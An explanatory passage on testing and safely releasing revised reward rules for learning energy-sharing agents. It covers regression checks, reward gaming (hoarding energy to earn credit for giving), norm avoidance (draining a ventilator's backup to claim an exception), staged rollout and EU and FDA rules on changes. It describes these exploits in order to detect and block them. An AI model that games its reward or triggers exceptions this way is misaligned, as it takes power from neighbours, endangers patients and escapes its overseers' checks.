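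The designers can use the same list for the second check. Before running the judge, they write down which scores they expect to change. The exception should affect only homes that have medical equipment and consume too much. These make up 8 of the 24 combinations, and those are the scores that change. However, a home with medical equipment that consumes 25% above average, gives energy to a neighbour and makes comfort more equal goes from 0.5 to 1. This is troubling because its agent could draw far more energy than the ventilator needs, give some of it away and earn full marks.

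Four judges and dozens of arguments produce too many combinations for people to review, so designers also need a fixed set of cases with agreed answers supplied by the residents. The revision should change the answer in some cases, such as a home whose ventilator has no backup. Other cases should test the limits of the exception, such as a home with a charged backup battery. Most should be cases where the answer stays the same, because a revision is more likely to do unnoticed damage where nobody intended a change. Someone other than the revision's author should keep a few cases secret. Otherwise the designers may keep editing until the rules handle only the cases they have seen.

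### Scoring both policies under both sets of rules

Comparing the agents' average reward before and after the revision is not a reliable way to do the third check, because the revision changed how the judges calculate the reward. The average can rise when behaviour hasn't improved, just as marks can rise because an exam is easier, and it can fall even when behaviour has improved.

The designers can separate the two effects by running the old and the new policy in the same simulated shortages and scoring each under both versions of the rules. Suppose the revision rewards agents for giving way to a neighbour's ventilator and penalises those that don't. The average scores might be:

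| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old policy | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| New policy | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The new rules lowered the old policy's score from 0.70 to 0.55, and retraining then raised the score to 0.75, so the agents have adapted well. Comparing only the reward before and after the revision would show a small gain of 0.05 and miss both of these changes. Under the old rules, the new policy scores 0.06 less than the old one, which is how much the new priority reduces performance by the old norm's standard.

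The reward could also have risen from 0.70 to 0.75 because the new rules were more lenient. The old policy would then score 0.75 under them too, and retraining would have achieved nothing. Chaput's experiments with added and removed judges scored each policy only under the rules in force at the time, so they cannot rule this out.

A further test is to divide the shortages by whether a ventilator is at risk. Suppose that half of them involve no such risk, and that both policies average 0.72 in that half, where the old and new rules give the same scores. The whole effect of the revision is then in the other half, where the new policy scores 0.78 under the new rules and the old policy only 0.38. If the new policy had instead dropped to 0.60 in the shortages with no ventilator at risk, retraining would probably have damaged behaviour that nobody wanted to change. A slight drop may be legitimate,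 since agents might now save energy in case a neighbour needs it later.

The simulation should include whatever random exploration the agents will keep after release. A learner such as Q-SOM often takes an action other than its best one, and those actions will affect the residents too.

### Hoarding in order to give

An agent can also score highly under the new rules by satisfying only their wording. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy so that it can be rewarded for giving it away. Suppose its rewards alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, averaging 0.5, while an agent that shares steadily receives 0.45 at every step. The hoarder then scores higher, although its neighbours only get back the energy it kept from them.

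The record of active arguments would expose this agent, but the two-by-two table would not, because the rules score the agent's behavior too highly. If "stored too much energy" was active just before 45 of the 50 steps at which the agent gave energy away, the gifts are probably part of a routine. Designers can search the record for such pairs without knowing in advance what trick to look for.

Chaput's repair adds an argument about hoarding at the previous step, which attacks "gave energy". If this lowers the reward for giving after hoarding from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent's average reward from hoarding and then giving falls to 0.35, and it does better by sharing steadily.

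However, the agent could escape the new argument by waiting one more step before giving. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* notes that the judges have a very limited history and suggests keeping a longer log of actions. The argument could then apply whenever an agent has given away no more than it stored from the shared supply during a shortage. A home that charged its battery from its own solar panels would still get credit for giving. The designers then have to retrain the agent and search the record again, since the agent may find another loophole.

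They should also measure outcomes that the rules do not mention, such as the energy each home gave away over a whole day minus the energy it took. These figures are harder to game because they never enter the agent's reward.

### Norm avoidance

An agent can also get around a rule by bringing about an exception that frees it from the rule, which is called norm avoidance. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In one version of Neufeld's vegan Pac-Man, the agent is allowed to eat an orange ghost in self-defence when the ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent has a reason to approach orange ghosts and make the exception apply.

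The medical exception could have the same effect. Suppose a home may use more than its equal share of power when its ventilator's backup battery is empty. Its agent could sell the energy in that battery at five o'clock and claim the exception at six. The agent would break no rule, but it would take power from the neighbours and put the patient at risk.

Alcaraz calls an exception the "defeat" of a norm, and distinguishes non-compliance, which means doing what the norm forbids, from a violation, which means doing so while no exception applies. With C = −1 for non-compliance, D = −1 for defeat, and 0 otherwise, the formula for a violation is:

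V = min(0, C − D)

The agent that sold its backup energy has C = −1 and D = −1, so V is 0, and a supervisor that looks only for violations would detect nothing. Under Alcaraz's definition, an action is norm avoidance if the norm is defeated, the agent does not comply with it, and at least one of two conditions fails:

1. Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
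2. The norm was defeated while the agent was on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

As worded, this requires an innocent agent to meet both conditions, but Alcaraz's examples treat either one as a sufficient excuse, which makes more sense. Alcaraz accepts non-compliance from a car that finds the road blocked, though it has not pursued some other goal, and from an agent that shares energy out of generosity, though that agent may itself defeat a norm.

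To apply the idea, the learner estimates how likely each action is to lead to a defeated norm. It counts as responsible for the defeat if it passed over an action that made this less likely. Alcaraz compares three strategies, each of which ranks its aims strictly:

- *Lex* first minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward.
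- *Lex-C* adds two aims before reward. It tries to reach as many goals as possible, and then to comply even with norms that an exception has suspended.
- *Lex-O* has the same order as Lex-C, but forgives an exception that the agent caused while pursuing another goal in a compliant way.

Alcaraz tested them in six tiny environments with no randomness, and compared them with a policy that only maximises reward:

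| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked, and there is no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A home may buy from the national grid only if it consumed less than it needs, so it consumes too little on purpose | Consume the right amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
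| A home consumes less because it shares with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only when late, so it waits for extra passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tram waits at a busy stop to serve more people | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails with the second car because the agent did not cause the obstacle, so nothing in its ranking discourages using the pavement. Only Lex-O gets all six cases right, but its advantage over Lex-C depends on the generous home case. Alcaraz acknowledges that someone who thinks the home should not buy energy after sharing could prefer Lex-C.

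The comparison was strict in one respect, because Alcaraz counted the worse path whenever a strategy rated two paths as equal. But Alcaraz chose the cases to match the factors in the definition, so the results show that the strategies implement the definition, not that they would catch avoidance in a neighbourhood of 80 interacting agents. The cases also don't cover agents that help each other. For example, two homes might buy the energy in each other's backup batteries just before a shortage so that both qualify for the exception.

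Responsibility also needs a careful definition. If the home's agent runs an ill patient's ventilator all afternoon, it has drained the backup battery by an action it could have avoided. Lex-O would excuse this only if the designers had listed running the ventilator as a goal. A simpler check is to count how often each exception applies before and after the revision. If backup batteries were empty in 5% of simulated shortages under the old policy and are empty in 30% under the new one, with the same patients and weather, the agents are probably causing the exception.

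### Whether people recognise the change

After these checks, the designers know how the agents behave, but residents may still not see this as the change they asked for. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* suggests a comparative moral Turing test, which Allen and colleagues defined in 2000. An evaluator reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and says whether one of them acted less morally. The machine passes if evaluators do not pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human.

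A pass would show that people who don't know a machine made the decisions find them no worse than a person's. Hiding the source is useful because some people may object to any decision by a machine. But the test is easier to pass with fewer comparisons. If evaluators judged the machine less moral in 14 of 20 comparisons, the difference would still not be significant at the usual 5% level.

The test also compares the agent with a person rather than with the revised norm. If that person still shares power equally, an agent that does the same can pass without adopting the medical priority. A description of a single step could even make the hoarding agent look generous. Evaluators who share a prejudice would not object when the agent acts on it.

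For a revision, comparing the old policy with the new one would be more informative. The designers can show residents what each policy did in the same shortage, without labels, and ask which one follows the rule the residents agreed on. A resident who guessed on ten such comparisons would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Each comparison should show several hours of behaviour at once, including who received less power, and the designers should include homes with ventilators among those they ask. They should also ask whether residents are happy with the result, because people can recognise the rule they voted for and realise that they dislike it.

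### Releasing in stages and going back

Simulated homes don't contain real patients, so even a revision that passes every check should reach the neighbourhood gradually. The designers can first run the new policy in the background, where it proposes actions while the old policy still controls the homes. This is safe and shows where the two policies differ, but it doesn't show how the neighbours would respond to the new actions.

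Software companies often go on to test an update on some of their users. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes two common methods: A/B tests, which randomly send some users the updated version, and private previews for selected customers. Random assignment by household works badly when homes share a power supply. If the update makes half the homes yield power to ventilators, homes with the old policy can take the power that the others leave. This makes the old policy look better for its users, but that advantage will disappear once everyone has switched. Updating a whole neighbourhood and comparing it with a similar one would be better.

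A trial without failures is weak evidence that rare failures won't happen. After 30 shortages in which no ventilator lost power, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The supervisor should therefore keep protecting ventilators throughout the trial. The designers should also decide beforehand what will stop the trial, and a single ventilator losing power should be enough.

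If the agents continue to learn after release, their behaviour will lag behind the rules for a time. To tell whether an agent is learning slowly or not at all, the designers can track how often the supervisor blocks its first choice. A rate that stays at 75% of shortages, instead of falling to, say, 40% and then 15%, suggests that the agent isn't learning. The supervisor doesn't block an agent for failing to use a new permission, so the designers should separately count how often homes with ventilators draw less than they need when the new rules would allow them more.

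To be able to go back to the earlier version, designers need to save its rules, policy, learner's estimates and any stored corrections together, and practise restoring them before release. If they restore only the old rules, the new policy stays in control and starts to adapt to them, while an old policy restored on its own will learn the new rules again.

Some effects of a revision will remain after the earlier version is restored. Restoring the software does not recharge a battery, and estimates saved in summer may be poor in winter. The earlier version also still has the fault that led to the revision. If the new policy causes trouble in schools, the designers can go back to the old one, but they should keep the supervisor's protection for ventilators.

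### When a revision counts as a new system

A revision can also create a legal duty to reassess the system. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements for such systems, before release. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. According to the *Recital 128* entry in the European Commission's online guide, the law then treats the system as new and requires another assessment.

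The European Commission's *Article 43* entry makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider could therefore plan for the learner's gradual adaptation, and perhaps for a range of consumption limits, but an entirely new priority is much harder to foresee.

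CERRE's examples show how unclear the boundary is. In one, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own interface. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Reordering priorities in an argumentation graph is similarly hard to classify. In another example, a planned update makes a hospital's system for rating surgical risk more accurate. A second system, which uses those ratings to decide when to raise an alarm, then performs worse although nobody has changed it. The neighbourhood's agents also adapt to one another, so designers should assess the combined effect of changes even when each one looks minor.

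Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE described as forthcoming in June 2026. CERRE also notes that whoever makes such a modification can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. A residents' association that edits the rules itself might therefore become legally responsible for the whole system.

The medical priority could itself make the neighbourhood's system high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that systems meant only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency do not have a safety function, while those meant to prevent risks to health do. Agents that balance comfort and cost therefore probably have no safety function, but agents that must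 keep ventilators running may have one. The definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people, so a lawyer would need to check the details.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, and for AI in regulated products, originally due a year later. It kept the existing 2030 deadline for older systems intended for public authorities. The dates now in force are:

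| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's *Recital 177* entry treats such a change as a substantial modification. An operator who released a system in 2027 could avoid the requirements by leaving its design unchanged, but a large revision in 2028 would make them all apply. This exemption spares operators from rebuilding old systems but also gives them a reason to keep outdated rules.

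The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

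The neighbourhood's agents are not medical devices, but a plan of this kind would suit them:

- **Modifications:** The designers may move the consumption limit to anywhere between 5% and 20% above average, and add machines to the list of medical equipment once a nurse approves them.
- **Protocol:** Each change must pass the four checks. The new policy may lose no more than 0.02 in shortages that the change should not affect, and no ventilator may lose power in 10,000 simulated shortages.
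- **Impact:** A higher limit leaves less power for other homes, so the designers must report how much less the worst-off home would receive.

The residents could approve this plan once and leave routine changes to the designers. A proposal to remove the medical priority, or to cut off homes with unpaid bills, would fall outside the plan and need another vote.
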